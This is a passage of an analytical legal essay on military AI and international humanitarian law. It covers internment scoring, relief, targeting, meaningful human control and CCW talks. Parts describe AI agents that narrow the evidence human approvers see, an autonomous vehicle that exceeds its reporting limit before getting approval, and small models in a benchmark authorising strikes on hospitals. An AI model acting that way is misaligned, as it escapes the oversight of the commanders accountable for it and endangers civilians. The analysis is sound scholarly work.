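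Automation can do more to reduce bias in the forecast. Zając points out that commanders tend to overrate the benefits of their plans and to value their troops' lives above those of civilians. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate of civilian deaths until it falls below the limit. A program has no such motive, though its makers could still build in an optimistic assumption. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Even if that claim is correct, greater accuracy would improve the factual information and forecasts but would not settle the value judgement.

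Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute draws a different lesson from the 2020 study. He would focus on the process before an attack and on how the armed force investigates civilian harm afterwards. This approach makes sense where reasonable people cannot agree on how much civilian harm would be excessive, because investigators can still find out whether a commander looked for civilians, considered the military advantage and learned from earlier mistakes.

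### Whether a threshold can be the judgement for a later strike

Zając argues that senior commanders can often judge proportionality hours or even days before an attack. They know more than a pilot about what a target is worth. They could decide the most civilian harm that would be acceptable for a particular target and set that as an autonomous weapon's limit. The weapon would estimate the harm when it arrived and attack only if the estimate was within the limit. He would also consider giving types of military equipment a "price tag" in acceptable civilian harm in conventional wars of attrition.

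The first of these ideas is compatible with the law. Article 57 addresses those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and a judgement can still hold a few hours after it is made. Suppose a general studies the command post in the afternoon, concludes that putting it out of action that night would justify up to five civilian deaths, and records why. If Baker later confirms that the bridge work is still going on and that the estimate is current, she and the general have together judged this strike. Lewis and Sweeney's definition seems to allow them to divide the work this way.

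A single limit on civilian harm for all command posts is set without considering what a particular attack would achieve. The rule concerns the concrete and direct advantage of an attack, and the value of a command post can change greatly when the enemy opens a second one. *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018) reports agreement that the assessment covers neither a single strike nor a whole campaign. A general could therefore judge a coordinated attack on six posts together, but a limit that applies to every command post for the rest of the war covers far more than that.

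Even a limit set for one target can become outdated. Zając replies that a weapon with old instructions is no worse than a submarine crew that has lost contact with headquarters. That may excuse a strike when nobody could have sent new orders, but it does not help an officer using decision support, who is present and can ask. The duty to cancel an attack can also arise when the military advantage disappears, even if the estimated death toll is still four.

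The officer therefore needs to know what the general assumed when setting the limit, as well as whether the estimate is below it. An army could attach the general's reasons and an expiry time to each limit, so that Baker could see that the figure of five depended on the bridge. If the engineers finished their work an hour ago, the general's judgement no longer applies to the strike, and someone has to make a new one.

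A limit that only forbids attacks is easier to justify. Because the law never requires an army to attack, the army may decide months in advance to forbid any strike on a command post that would probably kill more than five civilians. A forecast of six deaths is then enough to rule out the strike, but if the forecast is four, someone still has to decide whether destroying that particular command post would justify the expected deaths.

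## Detention, relief and other decisions away from the strike

Armed forces also make decisions about people they do not intend to attack. They detain civilians they consider dangerous, let aid convoys through or turn them back, and decide which captives are prisoners of war. Each decision has its own legal test, which determines how far an official may rely on software. Most of these decisions allow more time than a strike does, so officials will find it harder to argue that they had no chance to check the software's recommendation.

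### Interning a civilian

Internment is detention for security reasons, without a criminal charge. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 governs the internment of civilians in wars between States. It mainly protects civilians who are under the control of a warring State but are not its nationals. Article 42 allows a State to intern them on its own territory "only if the security of the Detaining Power makes it absolutely necessary". Article 78 requires "imperative reasons of security" for internment in occupied territory.

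Orkin explains in *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention* (2024) that, under both articles, the person must pose a threat that no milder measure can deal with. Milder measures include orders to leave an area or to report regularly to the police, according to the ICRC's *Internment pursuant to the Fourth Geneva Convention during an international armed conflict* (2024), which describes Norwegian practice. In the Delalić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a State needs "serious and legitimate reasons" to think the person may seriously prejudice its security, for instance by sabotage or espionage. Article 43 entitles the internee to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. The State must release the person once the reasons for internment no longer exist.

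Suppose officials are considering whether to intern Novak, an engineer at a port and a citizen of the enemy State. Lewis and Sweeney derive eight cognitive tasks from Articles 42 and 43. Someone has to define what counts as a threat to the State's security and establish that Novak is a protected person. Officials must gather security information about protected persons in the area. They must then determine whether he belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances, whether he is spying or committing sabotage, and whether he seriously endangers the State's security in some other way. On that basis they decide whether security makes it absolutely necessary to intern him in particular. If they intern him, they must keep reconsidering the decision.

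Software can help most with gathering information. It can search port records, translate Novak's messages and find him in camera footage. It might even find direct evidence of espionage, such as a message in which he sent an enemy officer a photograph of an ammunition ship. But officials must rely partly on a value judgement to determine whether interning him is absolutely necessary, because they have to decide how much risk a State must bear before it takes away someone's liberty.

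### Judging one person by what others did

American courts use software to predict how dangerous a defendant is when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. Deeks (2018) argued in *Predicting Enemies* that armed forces would inevitably adopt similar tools. In *Detaining by algorithm* (2019), she defended their use in detention, with conditions. A well-tested tool might predict danger more reliably than officials do, and it might recommend releasing someone they would have kept. Building one would also push an armed force to decide how many harmless people it was prepared to hold.

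Suppose a program places Novak in a group of 100 people who share his age, birthplace, occupation and pattern of phone contacts. If 30 of them would help the enemy if left free, a score of 30 per cent is accurate for the group but does not show whether Novak is one of the 30. Interning everyone with that score would mean locking up 70 people who would not have helped the enemy. McGregor (2019) argues that algorithms cannot make the individual decisions the law requires, because they work from correlations across groups. She adds that putting a human in charge does not solve this if that person cannot examine the result or defers to it.

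The Convention's history supports this argument less than one might expect. Its drafters rejected a proposal to require an individual determination at the outset, because a State might urgently need to detain very large numbers of people. But Orkin reports that the Convention requires case-by-case decisions according to the Yugoslavia tribunal, several military manuals and the ICRC. On that reading, a State that interns many people at once must ultimately justify holding each of them. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *GC IV*, the ICRC's updated 2025 commentary would apply the safeguards of Article 78 even during an invasion, before any occupation begins. Officials might therefore use a score to decide whose case to examine first, but they would still have to examine every case.

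A judge told Deeks that such tools were unfair because he considered only the person in front of him. She replies that a proven tool may be worth using even though it gives only probabilities, and that officials could still consider factors it omits, such as remorse. She also suspects that judges draw on their memories of similar defendants. That seems right, since any forecast of what Novak will do relies on what other people have done. But inferring danger from a photograph Novak sent is different from inferring it from his birthplace. Deeks writes that IHL allows a State to detain people only for their individual activities. The judge's objection is therefore stronger against scores based on traits such as birthplace than against statistics in general.

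Even a score based entirely on Novak's conduct would leave out part of the legal test. It would predict what he would do if the State did nothing, but the Convention also requires the State to consider whether he would still be dangerous if he had to report to the police every week or stay away from the port.

### Whether such a tool can work in a war

Bridgeman (2019) doubted that anyone could build a usable tool of this kind during a war. A predictive model needs plenty of reliable data about the population it assesses, and people on the other side of a conflict have little reason to provide it. Alliances also shift, so a sign that once identified enemy supporters may later point to the wrong people. She thought high error rates were likely, and that deferring too much to such a model could be inconsistent with a rule that permits internment only when absolutely necessary. She did not rule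 out every use, but asked whether the tools could ever be accurate enough and whether they would be worth the time and money.

Bridgeman also pointed out that the makers would need to know whether earlier detentions had been justified. This may be the hardest problem, because if the State interns Novak and no sabotage follows, nobody can tell whether internment stopped him or he was harmless all along. A court that grants bail can at least find out what the released defendants did.

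Human assessors do not always apply their own criteria consistently. Huq's *The Predicates of Military Detention at Guantánamo* examines the risk ratings given to detainees. Government documents listed participation in active hostilities and affiliation with a radical mosque as risk factors, but neither predicted a higher rating. This gives some support to the hope that software would be more consistent. But a program trained on those ratings would imitate the assessors, even if they had misjudged who was dangerous.

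Later writers have mostly added cautions. Lewis (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, noted that the detention rules for internal conflicts are even less clear, which leaves armed forces more room to copy problematic tools from domestic criminal law. Jelena Pejic, a former ICRC legal adviser, writes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that no cases of detention decisions driven entirely by algorithms have been publicly confirmed. She found hardly any public record of AI in military detention apart from biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints, irises and faces. She argues that a model should recommend detention only with very high confidence, and that a machine should never make the sole or final decision.

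In *Outsourcing humanity*, written for the ICRC, Hackett and Comninos (2025) say that armed forces could "shadow test" a program during real operations. The program would play no part in decisions, and experts would assess its output afterwards. Its mistakes during the test would not affect detainees, but the test still could not show what an interned person would have done if free.

The tools Bridgeman discussed were limited to a chosen set of characteristics. That limitation matters less now because a current language model can also use the letters and witness statements in Novak's file. The model still cannot determine from the file alone whether an informer lied.

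### What a review board must be able to see

Suppose officials interned Novak largely because of his score, and a board is now reviewing the decision. He needs to know the reasons in enough detail to challenge them, and being told that he is "high risk" does not give him that detail. Hackett and Comninos describe a double black-box effect, in which officials do not fully understand how the program reached its recommendation and also withhold relevant information from the internee for security reasons. They conclude that using a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with IHL.

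The board needs more than the score as well. To reconsider the decision properly, it would have to see:

- what Novak himself did, separately from anything the program inferred from other people;
- where the main pieces of evidence came from and how old they are;
- how often the program is wrong about people in his position, and how the testers established this;
- which milder measures the officials considered and why they rejected them;
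- what has changed since the last decision.

The board could then set the score aside and ask whether the rest of the file justifies internment. If it does not, the State is holding Novak because of the score alone.

At the later reviews, changes since the last decision matter most. Novak's birthplace and family ties will be the same in six months, so running the program again would produce nearly the same score. He could stay interned for the whole war without anyone really reconsidering his case. In Huq's study of Guantánamo, explicit threats by the detainee were the best predictor of a higher rating and the only factor that concerned behaviour during detention. A board that considers such behaviour at least takes into account something the internee can change.

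McGregor warns that decision-makers may be afraid to release someone against a program's advice in case an attack follows. Deeks raises the possibility of a default under which the military would free anyone with a low score unless an official made a compelling case for keeping them. Such a default resembles a casualty limit that only forbids strikes. The Convention never requires a State to intern someone against their will, so a low score can be enough reason to let Novak go, but a high score is only a reason for officials to look more closely at him.

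### Relief for civilians

Lewis and Wiheba ask whether States may rely on AI for humanitarian activities that IHL regulates. As of July 2026, they knew of relatively few public examples of States doing this extensively, but they warned that pressure to adopt such tools could grow quickly. They apply their framework to two hypothetical cases involving different duties.

One case concerns the duty to allow and facilitate the rapid and unimpeded passage of relief. Fighting has displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and a liaison officer is coordinating deliveries with an impartial humanitarian organisation. A model forecasts food shortages, predicts where people will move and proposes routes. The officer still has to assess civilian need, identify and protect relief routes, and recognise relief workers and their equipment. The model might reveal needs that officials had overlooked, but if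 its data are outdated, it might direct food to the wrong places or lead the officer to disregard what local people know about a road.

Relying on software to plan relief routes seems easier to justify than relying on it in an internment case. The duty concerns access for a whole population, and the officer can change a proposed route if drivers report that it is blocked. Reliance is harder to defend when officials use the software's forecast to turn a convoy away, because people may go hungry if the forecast is wrong.

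The other case concerns the duty to provide relief without adverse distinction (prohibited discrimination). Officials want to scan faces at distribution sites so that nobody collects aid twice. The program compares each face with a database of registered people and returns a match, a non-match or a flag for uncertainty. Lewis and Wiheba distinguish a result that leads an official to look further from one that in practice decides whether someone receives aid. People may be missing from the database, and the program may make more errors with some groups than with others.

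Suppose the program fails to recognise 1 per cent of registered people from one ethnic group and 5 per cent from another. If 10,000 registered people from each group come for food and officials follow every result, they will turn away 100 people from the first group and 500 from the second, even if no official means to discriminate. Officials could avoid this by giving food to people the program fails to match and correcting the records later, though some people would then receive duplicate rations.

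Another risk is that someone could later use data from the scans to find, detain or attack the people who came for food. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* reports that the ICRC expects a detaining State to collect internees' biometric data only in proportion to a legitimate purpose, and to keep that data secure. The same precautions would make sense at a food distribution site.

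Lewis and Wiheba draw no categorical conclusions and leave States to determine which parts of an activity need human judgement and whether a tool would support or displace it. They also ask whether the tool would serve the activity's humanitarian purpose. Faster aid distribution, for example, may reduce queues and fraud but still exclude the people who most need help.

### Prisoner status and legal advice

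A State may hold captured members of the enemy's armed forces as prisoners of war until active hostilities end. Their status alone justifies detention, so nobody has to assess how dangerous each prisoner is, and a risk score has no role. If a captured fighter's status is unclear, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention gives them a prisoner of war's protection until a "competent tribunal" has determined their status.

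The tribunal has to establish facts about the captive, such as whether he belonged to a particular force, and biometric software can provide useful evidence. Pejic reports that coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people in Afghanistan. A match can show who a captive is or link him to an earlier incident. It does not by itself show that he belonged to a force whose members qualify as prisoners of war, and the lack of a match proves very little, so the tribunal still has to weigh the evidence and reach a finding.

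Legal advice can affect all these decisions. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires States to ensure that legal advisers are available to commanders when necessary. In 2020 Lewis knew of few, if any, organisations rushing to automate advice on IHL, but he worried that lawyers might end up merely validating computed decisions. Armed forces have since adopted language models widely. According to the University of Amsterdam's *LegAId*, the US military requires its officers to use GenAI.mil, and the Dutch have launched a model called DefGPT. The project's researchers anticipate that commanders could ask such systems about their State's legal position or for an assessment of a planned operation.

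These systems can give sound answers. Futurism's *Strike One* describes an exchange in which a US military chatbot correctly identified a hypothetical order to kill two survivors as illegal. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for compliance with the law of war, at 92.0 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, scored 31.0 per cent. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign of recognising their protected status. Advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed.

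The benchmark tested decisions rather than legal drafting, but it suggests that lawyers should check the value judgements in a draft especially closely. It also shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. A unit in the field may have only devices with little computing power, which the small models are designed to run on. A lawyer can reasonably use a draft after checking its facts and legal sources and deciding whether its conclusion is right. If the lawyer signs it unread, the commander may wrongly assume that a human has considered the law.

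### How much individual judgement the wording demands

These duties can be ranked by how much judgement about a particular person their wording requires, from most to least:

1. **Internment:** "Absolutely necessary" requires a value judgement about one person's dangerousness and the available alternatives. Article 43 requires officials to revisit that judgement at least twice a year.
2. **Prisoner status:** The Third Geneva Convention requires a tribunal to make a finding about one person, but the question is whether that person fits a legal category.
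3. **Relief without adverse distinction:** Officials can help everyone in a hungry district without assessing each resident. They need individual judgement mainly when they consider refusing someone.
4. **Passage of relief:** "Rapid and unimpeded" describes how supplies should move, and its wording requires no finding about individual recipients.
5. **Legal advice:** Article 82 requires that advisers be available, but leaves the decision to the commander. If the advice concerns Novak's internment, however, it has to address the individual judgement that Article 42 requires.

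The ranking does not reflect how much harm a mistake can cause. Blocking a relief route may kill far more people than wrongly interning someone, so a program that plans routes may need more thorough testing than one that sorts detention files, even though the law allows the route planner to do more of the work.

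## Competing accounts of meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats discussing military software have mostly asked whether humans keep enough control over the use of force. Their usual phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons.

### A phrase that spread without a definition

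In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published the next month, contrasts this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the system properly applied IHL. A person would still have set the limits of the aircraft's mission, but Article 36 replied that this alone was not enough control.

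The group set out three requirements for "individual attacks". The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group conceded that existing law did not explicitly require such control and wanted a treaty that did.

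By May 2014 many States at a United Nations meeting had welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives some reasons for its appeal: people could use it without technical knowledge, it did not depend on predicting how the technology would develop, and it expressed an aim governments might share. Its vagueness also helped. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, explain in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that its supporters left the details open to encourage conversation and agreement.

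People soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase was ambiguous because it could mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Merel Ekelhof wrote that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

### What the main accounts require

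Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use. They objected to a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, that requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area and be able to stop the attack quickly. Nobody can stop a stone once it has left a sling, and commanders have lacked a full view of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult. If control in this sense has almost never existed in war, its absence does not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

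Their own account has three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and its operators must be properly trained. This excludes someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on, but not a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that appears only on sensors.

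Roff and Moyes are stricter about the level at which humans must decide. They want human legal judgement on each attack at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough. A weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw their account of control from philosophical theories of free will and moral responsibility. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their "tracing" condition requires that the system's results be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each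 action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not sufficient for control, because a person may influence one step but not others that matter more morally.

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof argues that control is distributed across the armed force's whole targeting process. Her example is an F-16 mission, which Jensen later borrowed. The pilot does little more than press a switch, so she thinks the useful question is how the organisation ensures control over its critical decisions.

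In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. They draw on mission command, a military practice in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and leave subordinates to work out how to do it. They argue that direct control loses the speed that armies want from autonomous machines, and that it fails when an enemy jams the radio link.

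In one fictional example, an autonomous vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's main purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves when the message arrives. Approval after the fact is acceptable for a detour, but a commander cannot verify a target or weigh civilian deaths after the strike, so the example does not show that a weapon could safely have the same freedom to exceed its limits.

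### An interceptor and a queue of recommendations

Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The same is true of definitions of control, so it helps to test each one on two very different systems.

Suppose Baker commands a ship's air defences. She releases an interceptor over a ten-kilometre stretch of sea for one hour, and it attacks incoming drones without her approval for each one. She has trained with it, knows its test results and has checked that there are no civilian aircraft or boats in the area. She can recall it by radio. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can also fire without a human pressing a button for each target.

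Adams works through a queue of buildings that a program recommends for attack. No weapon fires until he approves, and he can reject any recommendation. He sees a label and a score for each building and spends about five seconds on it.

| Account | Baker's interceptor | Adams's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Control, if the hour's interceptions form one attack | No control, because he lacks the information |
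| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | No control, unless he already knows enough to judge each strike |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if the interceptor responds to the right facts and reasons | Possible control, if the whole system does so and someone responsible understands it |
| Ekelhof | Control, if the force made the critical decisions properly | Control only if other people judged the buildings |
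| Hepworth and colleagues | Command, if Baker set a clear purpose and limits | Possible command by whoever set the purpose and limits, with little need for Adams |

Under most of these accounts, Baker has control even though she doesn't approve the interceptor's targets individually. Adams approves every target, but his control is doubtful under nearly all of the accounts. A rule that only required a human to approve each target would wrongly count Adams as having control and Baker as lacking it.

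The disagreement about Baker depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that an attack may include several uses of force against several targets, but the law does not specify how close together they must be. Intercepting ten drones that arrive in a swarm looks like one attack. If a second group arrives 40 minutes later from another direction, Baker may have to make a new decision, and under the strict account the interceptor would have to wait for that decision.

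The accounts differ more sharply about Adams if his program is excellent and the commander who introduced it understands it thoroughly. The program may respond to the right reasons, and its results may trace back to that commander, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could be met even though Adams has learned nothing about any building. Horowitz and Scharre would let Adams rely on decisions that other people have made, but not trust them blindly. Like Adams, Ekelhof's pilot does little more than press a switch when a computer indicates the moment, but people had examined the pilot's target beforehand. If nobody has examined Adams's buildings, control over those decisions is missing rather than distributed among several people.

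### Controlling a system and performing a duty

A person can control a system without performing a duty under Article 57, and vice versa. Control is the ability to start, direct and stop the system and to predict what it will do. Performing the duty means making a judgement that the law requires, such as whether a target is military or whether the expected harm would be excessive.

Horowitz and Scharre's ideal case of control is someone who kills an enemy combatant with a sword, an axe or bare hands, with no machine between the decision and the result. But a soldier who cuts down a stranger in the dark has the same control over the sword without having verified who the stranger is. Similarly, Adams can reject a recommendation or stop the queue, and this formal freedom to refuse satisfies Shany and Shereshevsky. He still has not judged whether the buildings are lawful targets.

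A person can also perform her duties without controlling the weapon. Suppose an artillery commander verifies a target, finds no civilians nearby, concludes that the attack is lawful and fires. If a family drives into the area while the shell is in the air, she can't stop the shell, but she performed her duties before firing. Similarly, a legal adviser in a targeting cell may contribute a careful judgement to the State's decision without any power over the aircraft.

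The two are still connected, because Baker can judge what an interceptor will probably hit only if it behaves predictably. The duty to cancel an attack when the facts change also requires a way to cancel it, where one is feasible. A weapon that nobody can predict or direct may therefore prevent its user from performing the duty. But good control only gives Baker the means to carry out her judgement. If she had never checked for civilian aircraft, being able to recall the interceptor would not have made up for it.

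Some definitions hide this distinction by treating legal judgement as part of control. In a later statement, Article 36 described meaningful human control as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning", which people must carry out separately for every attack. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also notes that Moyes's original arguments did not require physical control over the weapon. Anyone who meets such a broad definition has probably performed much of the duty, but through their reasoning rather than any power over a machine. Horowitz and Scharre's definition comes close to this, since it requires enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful. However, a person can have that information without using it, as Adams might if everything he needed were in a file he never opened.

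This distinction matters when a government says that a human remains in control of its targeting software. The statement may be true even if that human did not verify the target.

### AI agents upstream of the approver

The power to approve or reject may also give the approver less control when software selects what the approver sees. Davidovic (2026) makes this argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, where the "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The argument concerns AI agents, built on large language models, that can plan a task, use other tools, check the results and try again.

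Davidovic identifies four features that make agents attractive to armed forces, each of which also moves decisions away from people:

- **Initiative:** The agent decides when to send another drone or gather more data, and when to consult a human.
- **Interpretation:** It works out what an order means and how to reconcile conflicting reports.
- **Goal-oriented behaviour:** It divides a commander's aim into smaller goals and changes their order as events develop.
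- **Dynamic memory:** It uses earlier observations to interpret new ones, so it may treat two situations differently that look the same to an observer.

Suppose a commander tells an AI agent to find rocket stores in a district. Programmers usually had to decide in advance what older software should look for and when it should request human help. The agent can instead choose which streets to search, dismiss an informant's report as outdated, and accept a blurred image because a similar one proved accurate last week. It then presents five buildings to the commander. She decides about those five, but the agent has already selected which facts to rely on and which buildings to leave out.

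Davidovic proposes a modest minimum standard, under which human judgement must be part of the explanation for an attack. She compares the person who gives final approval to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out an alibi that video supported. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the mistake.

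Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent, but she thinks the agent reworks their intentions so much that those intentions no longer explain the result. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions for them to follow, so they would need another AI tool, which would also interpret the data it receives. The third is that a human may still choose the target. She replies that reasoning over a subset of data an agent has chosen does not count as human judgement in any substantive sense, and she calls insisting on final sign-off in such cases "little more than window-dressing".

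The argument is convincing about Adams. He approved whatever the agent gave him, so an investigator would have to look at the agent's choices to explain why one building was on his list and another was not. It is less convincing about an approver with independent evidence. If Baker sends her own drone over the five buildings and rejects two of them, her judgement helps explain why only the other three were struck. Commanders have also always worked from facts that their staff selected. Davidovic could answer that an agent, unlike a human staff, does not supply human judgement. That is a good reason to keep people involved in selecting the evidence, but later human decisions can still be meaningful.

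It is uncertain how far armed forces have gone in this direction. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre. But she quotes a January 2026 US strategy that calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Her argument concerns agents that fuse data or manage a battle, so it does not automatically apply to an interceptor that follows a fixed target profile.

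Hepworth and colleagues see the same abilities as an advantage. They want a machine to interpret the commander's intent, divide up the mission and act on its own initiative within limits. Clear limits would answer part of Davidovic's concern, but only if the machine cannot reinterpret them. She recommends that some safeguards operate without a language model interpreting them. For example, a fixed rule could require a recent image and an independent source before a building goes to an approver as a proposed target, which would leave the machine less room to decide what counts as enough evidence.

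Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She would put more effort into testing and other safeguards, and less into human judgement where it has no real effect. This may be sensible for reducing accidents, but it does not settle the legal question. If Lewis and Sweeney are right that a human must apply their mind to the duty, a State cannot replace ineffective human judgement with better testing. It must make the judgement effective again or keep the agent out of that part of the work.

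### Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become an "empty platitude". A government could promise it while using almost any system. A different objection is that the more precise definitions add nothing to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law of armed conflict already requires combatants to gather information about a target and the effects of a weapon before attacking.

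UNIDIR answers the charge that meaningful human control is vague by noting that IHL treaties also leave "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined. Similarly, no treaty specifies exactly what a reasonable commander would do, but judges could still use reasonableness as a standard to assess the shelling and sniping in Sarajevo. Legal standards often have to cover unforeseeable situations, and a precise definition of control might soon become outdated.

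The comparison helps only up to a point. Lawyers who disagree about a reasonable commander are at least assessing the same thing, a decision in light of the available information, whereas people who disagree about meaningful human control may be assessing a weapon, an operator or a whole organisation. Courts can gradually clarify a standard's limits, but States would first have to agree on what this one applies to. UNIDIR treated the phrase as a way to structure discussion, and thought that States would need a shared understanding of it before making it an international norm.

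Roff and Moyes have a better answer to the charge that the phrase adds nothing. Existing duties apply to an "attack", and an armed force could define that word so broadly that one decision covered a week of strikes across a province. A separate requirement of human control over each attack could prevent this, but only if States also agreed on how far one attack can extend. Baker would need to know that limit before releasing the interceptor, because it determines whether she must decide again when the second group of drones appears.

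## What States have accepted about human judgement

Governments have discussed human control over weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Many governments want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Talks began in Geneva in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of delegations from the member States.

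The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A text that all of them accept is good evidence of common ground, but it probably contains only what the most reluctant government would tolerate.

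### From guiding principles to a draft

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under another principle, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, but it may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. None of the principles requires a human to judge a particular target. Jensen could accept them all, since he holds the commander who deploys a weapon responsible for deploying it.

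In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or a voluntary document. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it repeatedly over three years. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is named after the group and the lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) it deals with. Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should provide it through measures such as these:

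- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, which includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and due regard for ethics.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- They ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
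- They ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.
- They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

"Context-appropriate" allows the degree of control to vary. A crew that uses an interceptor far out at sea may need fewer limits than one that uses it near a fishing port. The draft gives no method for deciding how much control a situation requires. It describes judgement and control as "needed", but introduces the measures with "should".

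The clause on legal assessment comes closest to the duties in Article 57 because it names both a human and a mental task. But the assessment concerns the effects of the weapon's functions, not each target, so a commander could apparently complete it before activating the weapon. The clause does not specify how thorough the assessment must be or whether software may prepare it. A lawyer could cite the clause to support Lewis and Sweeney's premise that a human must perform the duty. It gives much less support to their standard of a conscientious and intentional operation of mind, since a commander might claim to have made the assessment by skimming a memo that a language model wrote.

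The draft also included a warning that no part of it had reached consensus until every part had. It therefore shows what delegations were prepared to work with in December 2025, which is a weaker commitment than accepting it.

### An argument about word order

By July 2026 the chair had put the requirement of human judgement and control into paragraph 36 of a draft final report. Bonnie Docherty delivered Human Rights Watch's statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to the group on 1 September. It urged States to keep that paragraph and to link the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

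The ICRC also wanted to keep it, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the July draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers is a military objective only while it is used that way, and may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon reaches it. A tank is much less likely to change status between the commander's assessment and the strike.

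During the September session, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows why the change mattered to delegations. Israel supported it because the older phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design and operating limits, mission planning, and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of the controls an armed force uses. It considered human judgement about the law critical, with the various controls then putting that judgement into effect.

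Under the new order, a geographic limit written into the software can count as control while nobody is watching, if a human has judged the limit sufficient. That fits Baker's interceptor well. Greece and Canada preferred the original order but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Other delegations disagreed about how closely a human must be involved. Bangladesh worried that control exercised "directly or indirectly" could become remote or procedural. It wanted a human to decide based on the circumstances and anticipated effects of the attack, and considered a general legal assessment insufficient. Singapore opposed a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that an air-defence crew may have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, which is too little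 time to intervene meaningfully.

### What the adopted report kept and removed

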